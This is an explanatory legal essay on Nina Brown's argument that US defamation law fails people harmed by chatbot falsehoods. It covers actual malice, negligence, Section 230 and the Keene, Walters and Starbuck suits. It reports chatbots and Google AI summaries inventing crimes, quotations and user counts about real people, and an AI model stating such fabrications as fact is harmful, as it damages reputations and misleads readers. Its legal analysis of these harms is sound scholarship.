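# Nina Brown on why defamation law fails for chatbot-generated falsehoods

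## What did Brown argue, and what must a defamed person prove?

Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to someone else, that harms a person's reputation. In *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), the media-law scholar Nina I. Brown argued that when a chatbot generates such a statement, US law gives the injured person a claim that looks ordinary but is hard to win. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about a local accountant, and the answer describes a fraud conviction that never happened. The statement is false and damaging, and the user has read it. But a plaintiff in an American court must also prove the defendant's fault, meaning a blameworthy state of mind or carelessness. Brown doubts that a court can readily find the necessary state of mind in either the chatbot or the company that builds and offers it.

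Brown is an associate professor of communications at Syracuse University. Her field is the intersection of media law and technology, according to the Newhouse School's profile *Nina Iacono Brown*. She previously worked in advertising, attended Cornell Law School and practiced law for several years. She was still discussing AI and liability on the radio in 2026, in WAER's *The legal, copyright and ethics concerns of AI*.

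Brown's article appeared in a 2023 symposium on artificial intelligence and speech in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. Scholars had already argued at length over whether the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covers machine-generated text. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in *Risky Speech Systems* (2024), credits the symposium with taking up the more practical question of how courts should handle machine-generated text that the Constitution does not protect. Defamation is the standard example. Daniel Lyons likewise writes in AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* (2026) that the First Amendment does not bar a defamation claim over a demonstrably false and harmful output, though a court may still have to work out who the speaker is and whether that person is at fault.

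The article has four parts. Section I explains how chatbots work and why Brown considers them different in kind from earlier AI. Section II covers the difficulties of assigning liability under traditional defamation law. In Sections III and IV, Brown offers products liability, the law that makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm caused by defective products, as either a substitute for a defamation claim or a way to measure fault within one.

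### How a chatbot comes to state a falsehood

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. The system then adds one of the likelier tokens to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This basic procedure does not check the answer against a record of facts.

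The probable continuation is often also the true one. In Brown's example, a chatbot asked about the biggest scandal in baseball history describes the Black Sox Scandal of 1919, presumably because many documents connect those words. The training text may contain almost nothing about an obscure person such as the accountant, but it contains many passages that answer similar questions, and those passages include offences, courts, dates and sentences. A fluent answer therefore includes the same kinds of details. Catherine Wang and Micah Musser explain in *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* that a model asked about something its training data did not cover is likely to invent a plausible answer, which is usually called a hallucination.

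Wang and Musser gave three examples. One output stated that an Australian mayor had been in prison for bribery. Another accused a court reporter of child molestation; he covers trials for the abuse of minors, so his name presumably appears alongside such crimes because he wrote the stories. In the third, a search engine that used GPT-4 to summarise its results merged a professor with a convicted terrorist who had a similar name. The source was real but was about someone else, which suggests that connecting a chatbot to a search engine does not remove the danger. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), found no guarantee that a model's output would be faithful even to its training text. They described techniques that lower the risk but are not certain to eliminate it.

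This is the technical basis for Brown's main observation, that people built the system but did not choose its words. She writes that "a human was not pulling levers behind a curtain"; the developers had taught the chatbot to pull the levers itself. She compares chatbots to earlier machines that caused trouble with the language they produced. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa made violent statements to its users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting offensive messages within hours of its launch in 2016. Google's autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a search query, put words such as "rapist" and "fraud" after people's names, which led to defamation suits. Autocomplete is by far the closest precedent, because Alexa and Tay mostly offended or alarmed people without damaging any particular person's reputation.

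Developers don't choose a chatbot's individual sentences, but they do choose its training data and design, how to test it, and when to release it. Brown therefore qualifies her statement that humans were not responsible with "at least not directly". Her argument for using products liability instead depends on those earlier choices.

### The elements of a defamation claim

In *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), the lawyers T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson write that a plaintiff must show a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication, fault and damages. They add that this framework assumes an identifiable human speaker.

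The statement must be one of fact, because an opinion cannot be false in the relevant sense, and it must be about the plaintiff. It must also be published, which in law means communicated to at least one person other than the plaintiff. A single user's conversation with a chatbot can be enough, but an accountant who looks up only himself and shows nobody the answer has no claim. The plaintiff must also prove fault and harm. The harm may be to the plaintiff's standing in the community as well as to income.

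Defamed people did not always have to prove fault. The traditional rule in American states was strict liability, under which a publisher who got a damaging fact wrong had to pay, however careful it had been. Brown's difficulty would hardly arise under that rule, since no court would need to ask what anybody at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, knew or should have done about the false sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court changed the rule in two decisions about the press. Because it based both on the First Amendment, a state legislature cannot simply restore the old rule for chatbots. Relabelling the claim as products liability may not help much either. Kaminski notes that in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the Court required proof of the speaker's state of mind, and she is unsure whether it would accept products liability as a way around that kind of requirement.

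### Public figures and actual malice

The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) arose from a full-page advertisement that the *Times* printed in March 1960 in support of Martin Luther King Jr. and student protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. The advertisement got several details wrong. For example, it said that police had arrested King seven times, when they had arrested him four times, and that the college dining hall had been padlocked, which never happened. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued for libel (defamation in writing), although the advertisement never mentioned him. An Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. He did not try to prove a financial loss, and he did not need to, because Alabama law presumed both malice and injury.

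The justices reversed the judgment, mainly out of concern for its effect on future speakers. They reasoned that error is inevitable in free debate, and that critics who must guarantee every fact will withhold even true statements if they doubt they can prove them in court or cannot afford to try. The award was a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's own criminal libel statute. To give speech "breathing space", the Court ruled that a public official can recover for a falsehood about official conduct only by proving actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, the test does not require ill will. In 1967 the Court extended the rule to public figures, people such as celebrities and prominent campaigners who hold no office.

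Actual malice is hard to prove for two reasons. A plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" used in most civil cases. Recklessness also requires that the publisher had a high degree of awareness that the statement was probably false, and failure to investigate alone does not establish that.

In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's own files held news stories that contradicted the advertisement, and nobody had checked them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that those stories did not show that the *Times* "knew" of the errors, because a plaintiff must prove that the particular people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff gains little by showing that a developer's training data contained the truth about her. The *Times* had also declined to retract the statements for Sullivan. The Court found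 this insufficient as evidence of malice, partly because the paper had written to ask how the advertisement referred to him, but it left open whether a refusal to retract could ever count. That leaves some room for plaintiffs who notify a developer of a particular false output that the chatbot then keeps producing.

### Private figures and negligence

Most people are not public figures, and for them the governing decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth killed by a policeman. A magazine of the John Birch Society, a far-right organisation, called him a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter", falsely implied that he had a criminal record and described him as an architect of a plot against the police. The managing editor had verified none of it, but he knew nothing about Gertz beyond what was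 in the article and so was unaware that it was probably false. Under the *Sullivan* rule, Gertz would have lost.

The justices declined to apply that rule to him. They reasoned that private people have less access to the press, and so less chance to answer a lie, and that they have not volunteered for public scrutiny as politicians and celebrities have. (The point about access is weaker for chatbots, because an output appears on one user's screen and a public figure is hardly more likely than a private person to know whom to correct.) The states could therefore choose their own standard for private plaintiffs, as long as it required some fault. In practice the standard is usually negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. *Law Proofing the Future (2026)*, which applies this law to language models, also treats negligence as the typical minimum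 today.

*Gertz* paired the easier standard with a limit on damages. Traditional libel law let juries presume that a false statement had done harm and award large sums without evidence of it. After *Gertz*, a plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover only for actual injury, and must prove actual malice to get presumed or punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court defined actual injury broadly to include humiliation and mental anguish as well as lost standing. A plaintiff need not put a dollar figure on the injury but must present evidence of it. This could be a serious obstacle for the accountant, who would have to show how one answer, perhaps read by only one person, harmed him.

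Justice Byron White dissented from the ban on liability without fault. He argued that someone who circulates a falsehood is never blameless, since nobody was obliged to publish it. That argument would help someone suing over a chatbot's falsehood, but the majority rejected it. The majority also acknowledged that the actual malice rule would defeat many deserving plaintiffs, so an uncompensated victim does not by itself show that the law has failed. The Court accepted those losses to protect speakers who might otherwise stay silent. A company that sells automatically generated text may not need the same protection, but neither decision had reason to consider this. Courts have applied the reasoning outside defamation. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a case about a book that identified poisonous mushrooms as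 edible, in which a federal appeals court worried that the threat of liability would inhibit authors.

### The argument in numbered form

Against this background, Brown's diagnosis comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. A chatbot can generate a false statement of fact about a real person, and that statement reaches a reader in a way that counts as publication.
2. No human chose the words of the statement.
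3. The plaintiff must nevertheless prove fault: actual malice for a public figure, usually negligence for a private one.
4. Software has no state of mind in which a court could find actual malice, and the developer will almost never have had the required one.
5. Negligence, as courts have applied it to reporters and editors, supplies no ready measure of how much care a developer owed.
6. Therefore a person can suffer exactly the injury that defamation law exists to repair and have no defendant against whom the claim will succeed.

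Brown's introduction supports some of these premises more strongly than others. She treats premise 1 as more or less settled, citing documented cases of defamatory output, and she states premise 2 outright. On premise 4, she writes only that the state of mind will be "difficult to assign" to a chatbot or its developers; the stronger "almost never" comes from Kaminski's account of the article. Premise 5 is an inference from her remedy. She proposes products liability partly as a framework for assessing fault inside a defamation action, and she would have little need for one if ordinary negligence were already adequate.

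Brown frames the difficulty as one of *mens rea*, or guilty mind. That term describes actual malice well but negligence badly, because a court can find a company careless by comparing its conduct with what a reasonable company would have done, whatever anyone there knew or believed. Premises 1 to 4 are therefore enough to defeat most public figures' claims, but the accountant loses only if premise 5 is also true or if he cannot prove an actual injury.

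## Does a chatbot's answer count as a factual statement published by its developer?

Brown gives little space to the questions that come before fault. In her introduction, she describes the difficulties that arise "when a chatbot publishes defamatory speech", as though publication were established. But nobody can sue a chatbot, so premise 1 helps a plaintiff only if the publisher is a person or a company, usually the developer. A developer can argue that a private answer to one user is not publication, that the words are other people's, or that no sensible reader takes a chatbot's output as a statement of fact.

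### One answer, one reader

When the first complaints about ChatGPT appeared, some scholars wondered whether the usual idea of publication applied. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, asked in The Washington Times (2023), "How does publication work in that framework?"

In deciding whether a statement was published, a chatbot's answer is usually treated like a letter. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar whose *Large Libel Models?* appeared in the same symposium as Brown's article, explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* that defamation law has always covered personal letters, telephone calls and notes in an employee's file. In the National Constitution Center's *AI and Free Speech*, the defamation scholar Lyrissa Lidsky agreed that communication to one third party is normally enough for defamation. Some related claims,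 such as "false light", a privacy claim about misleading publicity, require the plaintiff to show that the statement reached the public at large or something close to it. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, adds that a defamation defendant must have made the communication intentionally or negligently.

The words "intentionally or negligently" apply to the act of communicating, and a defendant can intend to communicate a statement without knowing that it is false. They therefore don't bring back Brown's problem, even though nobody at OpenAI intended the sentence about the accountant. Under the Restatement, a writer is not liable if a stranger unexpectedly finds a private note in the writer's desk, but can be liable for carelessly leaving the note where others can see it. A company whose service exists to send answers to users is hardly like the writer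 with the note in the desk. OpenAI nevertheless argued in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia suit by a radio host, that ChatGPT's output was not publication. The judge declined to dismiss the case but gave no reasons, according to Lambert in *Defamation in the AI Age*, so the decision does little to settle the question.

Who reads the answer matters more. An accountant who is the only reader of a chatbot's false answer about him cannot sue. Forwarding it to colleagues may not help him because, with some exceptions, courts usually treat someone who knowingly passes on a falsehood about himself as its publisher.

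If a friend types in the question, the answer reaches a third person. But if the accountant sent the friend to the chatbot in order to create a lawsuit, the developer can raise consent, an old defence against plaintiffs who deliberately obtain the statement they sue over. Google made a similar argument against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who sued it over false accusations from its AI tools. It told the court that Starbuck had misused the tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone whom the outputs misled (Brittain, 2025).

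The friend may also know the accountant too well to believe the answer. In refusing to dismiss Starbuck's suit in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) held that disbelief does not defeat the claim in Delaware, but Google reads *Walters* as making belief part of the test in Georgia. Either way, disbelief weakens the plaintiff's case for damages. A reader who thinks the answer is nonsense thinks no less of the accountant, so actual injury is hard to show.

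The larger difficulty for a plaintiff is finding out who read the statement. A newspaper libel leaves thousands of identical copies, but a chatbot's answer appears on a private screen and may differ the next time someone asks. The plaintiff may learn of it only by accident, and the developer holds any records of who else saw it.

### Section 230 and the developer's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents someone defamed in a social media post from suing the platform. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by *another* "information content provider", a term that covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A chatbot's developer therefore loses this protection if it is partly responsible for creating the false sentence. If courts decide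 instead that the developer merely passes along other people's information, they will dismiss the claim without considering fault.

Volokh argues in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, that the developer is responsible. In *Zeran v. AOL*, the leading early case, a federal appeals court explained that § 230 immunity protects intermediaries that carry other parties' messages. The accusation against the accountant originated with the chatbot, so there was no other party's message to carry. Courts also deny immunity to a service that materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful, and a program seems clearly to do this when it assembles a fraud conviction from text containing no such accusation.

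He also argues that immunity would leave a person injured by a hallucination with nobody to sue. In an ordinary Section 230 case, the injured person can at least in theory sue whoever wrote the post, but a hallucination has no such author. Brown's second premise therefore helps the plaintiff, because the developer cannot point to an outside person who chose the words.

The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, contends that language models "remixing and predicting speech" would generally qualify for immunity as computer services rather than content providers, since they draw on text that other people wrote. Volokh replies that human writers also get their words from elsewhere. Courts have given immunity to people who copy an existing accusation from the web into their own posts, but someone who builds a new accusation out of single words from a hundred web pages gets none.

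Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the "remix" defence should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it. That may be hard to prove, because the plaintiff would have to show that the information is absent from an enormous body of text that the developer controls.

Some answers also fall between copying and invention. Following the legal scholar Derek Bambauer, Volokh accepts that a model that accurately restates something from its training data in new words may still be immune. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that immunity depends on technical design. They separately consider a basic language model, a system that only quotes, one that retrieves documents before answering, and one that its developer has adjusted using human feedback.

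The quoting system has the best claim to immunity, since it resembles the search-result snippets for which a federal appeals court held Google immune in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*. Immunity is less clear for a system that retrieves a web page and then generates its own summary. The developer can blame the page's author for an accusation that appears on the page, but not for one that first appears in the summary. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability. They warn that the rule courts adopt will influence which designs companies build.

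Even without immunity, a court may have to decide which company is the publisher. Bloomberg Government lists the system's owner, its developer and its deployer as candidates. A bank might offer its customers a chatbot that runs on another company's model, in which case both companies would have contributed to the answer. This problem doesn't arise in the suits against Google, because Google both built the AI and runs the service.

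The Munich Regional Court held Google directly responsible for generated text and issued a temporary injunction after AI summaries in its search results wrongly linked two local publishers to scams, as UTS (2026) reported. The court also found that such summaries have no free speech protection because an algorithm produces them, according to Security Management. Google said it would appeal. German courts apply neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment, so the decision is weak evidence of what American judges will do. It does show that a court can accept that no human chose the words and still hold the company responsible for them.

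### Whether output states a fact

Dan Burk raises a more radical objection in *Asemic Defamation, or, the Death of the AI Speaker* (2024), arguing that a chatbot's output may not state anything. "Asemic" writing looks like writing but has no meaning. In his law course notes, *AI and Defamation*, Grimmelmann calls Burk's article the "most pungent" argument that AI outputs are not meaningful enough to defame anyone.

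The intuition behind this kind of argument is that a reporter who writes that the accountant committed fraud is trying to tell readers something, while a language model selects tokens by probability and nobody is using those tokens to tell the reader anything. Any resemblance between the model's sentence and an accusation would then be accidental. If that is right, the plaintiff has no statement of fact to sue over, and the developer doesn't even need a disclaimer.

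In *The Defamation Machine*, Grimmelmann replies that lawyers need not accept the answers given by philosophers of language. The law already treats corporations as capable of defamation, although they are artificial persons too. The comparison is limited, because a corporation's statements usually come from employees who meant something by them. A better reply is that courts ask what a reasonable reader would understand the words to assert. The accountant loses clients because of what those clients understood, whether or not anyone meant it. Burk's point is stronger when the law considers the speaker's state of mind, as it does with actual malice.

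Because the test is how readers understand a statement, developers can also argue that they warn users about errors. Volokh rejects this argument in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*. A user who accepts a chatbot's terms may give up some of his own rights, but he cannot give up the accountant's. A newspaper could not call a named man a child molester and escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. People who repeat a rumour are liable even if they say they don't believe it. The law excuses some repetition, such as when a parent warns an adult child of a rumour about a future spouse, but it would not need such exceptions if "this may be wrong" were always enough. Volokh thinks that labelling the output as fiction might work, but developers don't do this because they want customers to rely on the product.

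The newspaper comparison is imperfect because readers assume that a newspaper checked a specific accusation, whatever warning it prints, while an experienced chatbot user may know that nobody checked anything. But *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* describes false outputs that read just like true ones, with invented quotations from reputable sources, and chatbots that are accurate often enough to earn trust. Greater accuracy may even help a plaintiff prove this element, since people have more reason to believe a rare falsehood from a system that is usually right.

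In *The First Stab Theory*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh writes that perhaps the strongest argument for immunity is that a chatbot's answer is only a tentative first step in the user's research. Google made a version of this argument in a federal court in Illinois.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene is an author and television producer. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he worked for the FBI as a prison informant, gathering evidence against a suspected serial killer named Larry Hall. Keene's memoir about this became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

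Keene sued over four AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google displays with its search results. Reason lists the statements, which he dates to between 24 May and 27 June 2025, and the searches that produced them:

| Search | Statement about Keene | Did the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | Serving life without parole for multiple convictions | Yes |
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | Serving life without parole for murdering three women | Yes |
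| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | Convicted of drug trafficking | No |
| "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" | Serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Yes |

Each overview cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement. The system may have confused Keene with Hall, as the search engine in Wang and Musser's example merged a professor with a terrorist. Relatives, friends and acquaintances saw the first two overviews. Keene complained to Google on 27 May, on 31 May and after 27 June. He alleges that Google apologised each time and attributed the statements to an AI error.

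On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin allowed three of the four claims to proceed. The drug-trafficking claim did not proceed, presumably because Keene had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy, although he later obtained an expungement.

Google argued that AI Overviews are "starting points" and that a disclaimer tells users they may include mistakes. Keene answered that his lawyer had run test searches and found no disclaimer. On a motion to dismiss, the judge had to assume Keene's allegations were true, so he analysed the statements as if there were no disclaimer. Google also argued that users could have checked the linked Wikipedia page. Durkin thought the link made things worse, because a citation suggests that the summary reports verifiable facts from the source, and many ordinary users would see no reason to open it.

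Google's third argument relied on *Walters*, where OpenAI had won summary judgment partly because a reasonable reader in the user's position could not have taken the output as fact. Durkin found the situation entirely different. The user in *Walters* was a journalist who had deliberately asked a chatbot to summarize a legal document. He had received fictional answers before and had seen several warnings, and ChatGPT had responded in the same exchange that it could not do what he asked. Someone who searches Google for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants a fact and has not asked an AI to produce any work. Durkin also cited Google's own description of search as connecting users with "relevant and reliable information".

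This distinction helps people defamed by search summaries, but its effect in chatbot cases is less clear. A user who asks ChatGPT whether the local accountant is honest wants a fact, like the person searching for Keene, but knowingly uses a chatbot, like the journalist. The accountant has a good argument if courts focus on what the user wanted, but if they focus on the kind of product and its warnings, he may lose before they consider whether the developer was at fault.

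Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the ruling treats Keene as a limited public figure (a public figure only for certain subjects), so he must prove actual malice. In an amended complaint filed on 14 October, he alleges that the statement about a life sentence in Butner appeared again on 15 June 2026, and that later overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a former drug "kingpin". He argues that Google's failure to correct its errors over seventeen months shows actual malice. His allegation about the Butner statement is probably the most useful, because it concerns a falsehood from the original dispute that was repeated almost a year later. Google would not necessarily have learned of the gun-dealing claim from his earlier complaints. As of mid-October, Google had not answered the amended complaint.

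Disclaimers remain the most serious of these obstacles, because Durkin postponed the issue and Google can raise it again once there is evidence of what users saw. Publication is mostly a problem of proof. Burk's argument has not really been tested in *Starbuck*, where, as Adams noted, Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory. Google also did not include Section 230 among its three grounds for dismissal, and Law Disrupted's *Defamation and AI* describes its application to AI output as unresolved. Section 230 is the bigger risk for plaintiffs, since an appeals court that accepted the defence could end many of these suits without reaching Brown's question about fault.

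## Can anyone be said to have known that the statement was false?

A public figure must prove actual malice, so a senator who sues over a chatbot's answer has to show that someone knew the answer was false or strongly suspected it. Brown rules out the chatbot itself. In a central passage of her article, quoted in Clay Calvert's *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation* (2025), she writes that chatbots "lack mental states" and cannot act carelessly or recklessly. She is slightly more cautious about knowledge, writing that they "likely cannot 'know' information is false".

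To lie, a speaker must believe that a statement is false, and recklessness in defamation law requires at least serious doubt about its truth. A language model computes a probability for each token, which measures how well the token fits the text before it. A low probability is therefore not the same as doubt about whether a statement is true. A true sentence can score poorly because its wording is unusual, and an invented guilty plea can score well because guilty pleas are common in stories about bribery.

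The developer's employees do have mental states, but actual malice depends on what particular people believed about a particular statement when it was published. An editor normally reads an article before the newspaper prints it, whereas the first person to read a chatbot's answer is usually the user. Walters, the Georgia radio host, sued OpenAI over an output suggesting that he had embezzled money. Calvert reports that OpenAI argued there was no evidence that anyone at the company knew about the output before the user saw it, let alone knew that it was probably false.

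OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents facts, and its terms of use warned about this. Walters argued that this knowledge was enough to prove actual malice. Volokh disagreed in Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here*, because nobody at OpenAI knew about the particular false statements unless Walters had told the company. Every newspaper editor knows that some article this year will contain a serious mistake. If that counted as knowing that a given article was false, the press would lose the protection that *Sullivan* gave it.

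This comparison weakens as the error rate rises. Suppose a developer's own tests found that most of its chatbot's answers about minor politicians contained an invented crime. Its staff would have reason to think that the next such answer was probably false, even without reading it. A plaintiff could argue that releasing the chatbot anyway was reckless, but would need evidence about that kind of answer, because a general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes proves much less.

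RonNell Andersen Jones, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the journalism review CJR that she sees a path to liability for AI companies. The challenge, in her view, is to shift the inquiry to the mental state of the people who create the systems.

### One accusation, before and after a letter

Suppose a chatbot's answer accuses the senator of taking a bribe from a road builder and describes a guilty plea that never happened.

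| Date | Event | Who knows that the accusation is false? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A voter asks about the senator and receives the accusation | Nobody who has seen it |
| 9 March | The voter forwards it to the senator | The senator |
| 12 March | Her letter reaches the developer's legal department, with the question, the answer and a search of court records | The senator |
| 16 March | A company lawyer reads the letter and checks the records | The senator and the lawyer |
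| 20 March | The lawyer tells the engineer who runs the chatbot's output filter | The senator, the lawyer and the engineer |
| 4 April | A second voter asks the same question and receives the same accusation | The senator, the lawyer and the engineer |

The senator cannot prove actual malice for the answer of 2 March, even with her letter, because the developer's staff learned the truth only after the chatbot gave that answer. Her claim over the answer of 4 April is much stronger, because by then two employees knew that the accusation was false, and one of them could have tried to block it. A complaint to a newspaper usually arrives after the edition is printed, too late to show what the editors knew when they published it. But the chatbot generates a new answer for each user, so the senator can point to a publication that came after her letter.

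Small changes to the facts could defeat her claim. If the second voter had asked on 18 March, only the lawyer would have known the statement was false, and the developer could argue that a lawyer is not responsible for what the chatbot publishes. If the April answer had accused her of drunk driving, nobody at the company would have known this was false, because her letter was about a bribe.

### Notice as a source of knowledge

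Volokh agrees with Brown about the design stage. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he considers it highly unlikely that a company will know at that stage that its program will defame a particular person. But he argues that the company can gain the knowledge later through a specific complaint. His example is a man he calls R.R., whom an AI program's output linked to a federal crime, with invented quotations attributed to real publications. R.R. could tell the company that the quotations don't exist and that there is no record of any prosecution. Someone there would then know that the program was producing a falsehood.

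Volokh calls his solution notice-and-blocking. The company would add a program that checks each answer against a list of assertions people have shown to be false before the user sees it, so it would not need to retrain the model. If the company fails to do this fairly promptly and the accusation keeps appearing, he thinks it is acting with knowledge or recklessness. Taking reasonable steps to block the accusation would protect the company from that charge, even if the filter sometimes failed.

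Such a filter would certainly make mistakes. If the senator had complained about the phrase "accepted a bribe", it might miss "took kickbacks", or block an accurate report about her vote on a bribery bill. Volokh accepts this but thinks the company should have to prove that adequate filtering is impractical. He points out that developers already try to suppress other unwanted output, such as racist role-play.

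A company might also try to avoid knowledge by leaving its complaints unread. Failure to investigate is not enough to show actual malice, but deliberately avoiding the truth can be enough, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), which Volokh cites. The plaintiff in that case had made tapes available that supported his side, and nobody at the newspaper listened to them. By analogy, a developer would have to read R.R.'s complaint and make basic checks. Volokh would not require it to investigate a real dispute, such as when a chatbot accurately repeats an accusation from a credible newspaper and the subject denies it. His proposal therefore works best for statements the chatbot made up entirely, which are also the cases where Brown finds no human author.

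He compares the developer to a bookshop. A bookseller doesn't write the books, but can be liable for continuing to sell one after learning that it contains a specific libel. This answers the objection that no employee composed the accusation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the bookseller knows that the book is still on the shelf, while the engineer in the senator's case may not know whether the chatbot will produce the bribery claim again. A careful plaintiff would therefore send the developer the exact question and show that asking it several times produces the same accusation. Once the engineer has repeated the test and seen the result, it is hard to argue that nobody expected the answer of 4 April.

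Notice-and-blocking substantially narrows Brown's claim, because it gives public figures a way to prove actual malice for repeated outputs, though not for the first one. People cannot complain about a statement they never hear of, and an accusation that appears only once may do its damage before anyone at the company could know about it.

### Creators, users and machines

Tenzer (2023), in *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic than Brown. She argues that AI does little to disrupt proof of defamation and that plaintiffs can still succeed, because people and companies create and curate AI systems and other people repeat what the systems produce.

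Her point about users is sound. A journalist who doubts the bribery story but publishes it anyway has actual malice in the ordinary sense, wherever the story came from. Calvert also thinks suits against journalists who recklessly copy chatbot errors may be winnable. But this gives the senator a claim only against someone who repeated the accusation, and the first voter may have read it and changed his vote without repeating it.

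Tenzer's argument about creators helps private figures suing for negligence more than it helps plaintiffs who must prove actual malice. An engineer who chose poor training data may have been careless, but probably had no belief at all about the senator.

In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves want to give developers more protection by leaving "breathing space" in defamation law for hallucinations, as the law does for some human errors. In return, developers would have to warn users about hallucinations and keep search records for a limited time, so that plaintiffs could prove who saw a statement. A developer that met these duties would count as a distributor, like Volokh's bookshop. The records would solve a real problem for plaintiffs, but they wouldn't show what anyone at the company believed about the statement.

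In *The Defamation Machine*, Grimmelmann challenges Brown's premise that a chatbot can't know anything. He compares computers to corporations when discussing meaning, then extends the comparison to knowledge, which he treats as a separate problem. He has also discussed the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding the language. Brown's description of chatbots as algorithms following instructions relies on a similar intuition. Grimmelmann thinks judges need not settle the Chinese Room argument first.

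They would still need a workable definition of knowledge. A corporation knows things through its people, so the corporate precedent does not show how to find knowledge in software. One possible test is whether the chatbot contradicts itself. Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot Gemma produced accusations of sexual abuse against him and then, when challenged, produced text describing them as fabricated. A person who did this would look like a liar, but the challenge may only have made a retraction the language model's most likely next output. Grimmelmann himself directs his students to Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that AI systems lack the intentions that some kinds of liability require.

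Courts could instead relax the actual malice requirement. In her Jotwell review, Kaminski thinks the reasoning in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about threats, leaves room to move away from specific intent, and she wishes Brown had addressed this. But the justices in *Counterman* shared the worry behind *Sullivan* that people who are unsure what the law prohibits will also withhold lawful speech.

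A developer that fears lawsuits could make its chatbot refuse questions about senators. This weakens the case for relaxing *Sullivan*'s rule, which is that a chatbot itself does not fear lawsuits and has no opinions to suppress. Volokh argues that AI output has the same First Amendment protection as a newspaper's, partly because readers have an interest in receiving it. On that view, the loss of true answers about politicians is a reason to keep the rule even when no person wrote the answer. *Counterman* does not settle this, and a trial court would still have to follow *Sullivan*.

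### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, the conservative activist, tried to meet the actual malice standard by alleging that he had warned Google repeatedly. In his *Complaint*, Starbuck (2025) says the dispute began in December 2023, when he learned that Bard, an early Google chatbot, was falsely describing him as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer. On 13 December he posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and he emailed her the details. He posted again on 22 February 2024, also tagging a senior director for Bard, who then followed his account. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help and had resigned. Starbuck's lawyers sent Google further warnings on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal support team confirmed receipt.

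He sued in October 2025 over 22 outputs that he says were produced between 14 August and 17 October that year. More than half contain accusations of sexual misconduct, abuse or stalking against him. Four connect him with the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, although he says he was in Tennessee that day. The last describes him shooting a man in the leg in a Nashville car park. Google does not claim that any of the outputs is true.

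On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit. The decision depended heavily on Delaware procedure. A plaintiff there may allege malice in general terms and needs to show only that success is possible on the facts alleged, while federal courts require it to be plausible. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion between Volokh and Jane Bambauer, another author in Brown's symposium, describes the state's pleading rules as "unusually permissive". Google assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on that question.

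Google argued that Starbuck had not said who received the outputs. Starbuck pointed to his children and colleagues, a woman whose mothers' group had seen a Google AI biography of him, and a stranger who believed he had taken part in the riot. He also relied on a Gemini output stating that false information about him had reached 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was accusing its AI of constant fabrication while asking the court to trust this number. Adams allowed the figure because the system might conceivably track its users and have counted them correctly, but warned that it could be difficult later to prove who read the outputs.

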